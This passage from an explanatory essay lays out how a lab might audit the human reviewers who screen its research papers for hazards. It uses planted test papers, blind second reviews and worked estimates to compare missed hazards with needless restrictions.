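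Deadlines protect authors from endless delay, but they are riskier because they can make reviewers rush, as drug reviewers appear to have done when theirs approached. When a hazard review runs late, the paper should go to a second reviewer rather than be released automatically, which would reward authors for submitting something too complicated to check in time. The audit should list papers still waiting as delayed work.

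Independent reporting lines would help most where authors or their managers can punish a refusal. Houston's test-makers belong to a quality division, separate from the laboratories, that reports directly to the executives. A hazard reviewer's promotion should likewise not depend on the head of research or the head of communications. But a reviewer protected from authors may still fear a public scandal, and so become more cautious than before. An organization that makes its reviewers independent should therefore also count their wrongful blocks and have someone senior read the count.

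### An audit plan for 400 papers a year

Consider a lab that reviews 400 papers a year. It releases 360 as written, and withholds, delays or cuts the other 40. Its board appoints an auditor who does not report to the reviewers or their managers. Three outside experts must agree on the right answer for each test paper before the auditor uses it. The auditor then carries out the following checks, spread across the year:

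| Check | Number of papers | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hazardous papers | 20 | How many hazards reviewers miss |
| Planted harmless papers that look alarming | 20 | How easily appearances lead to refusal |
| Blind second review of restricted papers | 20 of the 40 | Wrongful blocks |
| Blind second review of released papers | 40 of the 360 | Mistaken approvals |
| Work that researchers posted without review | 20 | Hazards that reviewers never saw |

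The planted papers and second reviews add 100 reviews, or 25% more work, compared with about 10% for the NeurIPS experiment. The auditor can skim the unreviewed work and flag anything worrying. A lab that cannot take on all this work could plant half as many papers each year and wait twice as long for the same precision.

Suppose the reviewers catch 18 of the 20 hazardous test papers. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% range runs from 1% to 32%. They also refuse five of the 20 harmless papers, which the auditor chose because they look frightening. This suggests that the reviewers rely too much on appearances, but it doesn't mean they refuse a quarter of all harmless work.

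In the second reviews, the panel concludes that six of the 20 restrictions were needless and that one of the 40 releases was a mistake, because that paper's chance of harm was above 4.8%. Scaled up to the whole year, this gives about 12 needless restrictions (range 7 to 19) and nine mistaken releases (range 1 to 45). The second range is almost useless because the estimate depends on a single case.

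The planted papers can narrow the estimate of how many hazards reviewers missed. If 12 of the 40 restrictions were needless, 28 were right. If reviewers catch 90% of hazards, they must have received about 31 to catch 28, so they missed about three. A miss rate from 1% to 32% would put the number missed between zero and 13. This estimate assumes that real hazards are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, and it could be far too low if the planted ones were easier.

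The lab can then compare the losses from the two kinds of error. Suppose each mistakenly released paper had a 20% chance of causing harm. Releasing such a paper loses 20 units on average and blocking it loses 4, so each mistaken release adds a loss of 16 units, and three add 48. If each needlessly restricted paper had a 1% chance of causing harm, each restriction added a loss of about 4 units, and 12 added about 47. The two kinds of error look equally serious, but the losses from mistaken releases could be much larger, because 13 would add 208 units, while even 19 needless restrictions would add only 75. The auditor should therefore start with the two hazardous test papers that got through.

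The right fix depends on why reviewers missed the hazards in the two papers. If both papers arrived in the week before a product launch, the lab should move reviews earlier or let the reviewer postpone publication. If a reviewer approved them after reading only the summaries, the lab should reduce reviewers' workloads or supervise them better. Requiring another signature on every paper would be a poor response to either problem and would probably lead to more needless restrictions.

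The auditor also allows the six needlessly restricted papers to be published and sets dates for reviewing the rest. A year later, somebody checks whether other groups have released the same results and whether any harm followed. If the reviewers keep missing two of every 20 planted hazards, three years of tests would narrow the range for their miss rate to between 4% and 21%. By then the lab should also have replaced its older test papers, because reviewers talk to each other and will remember the ones that fooled them.
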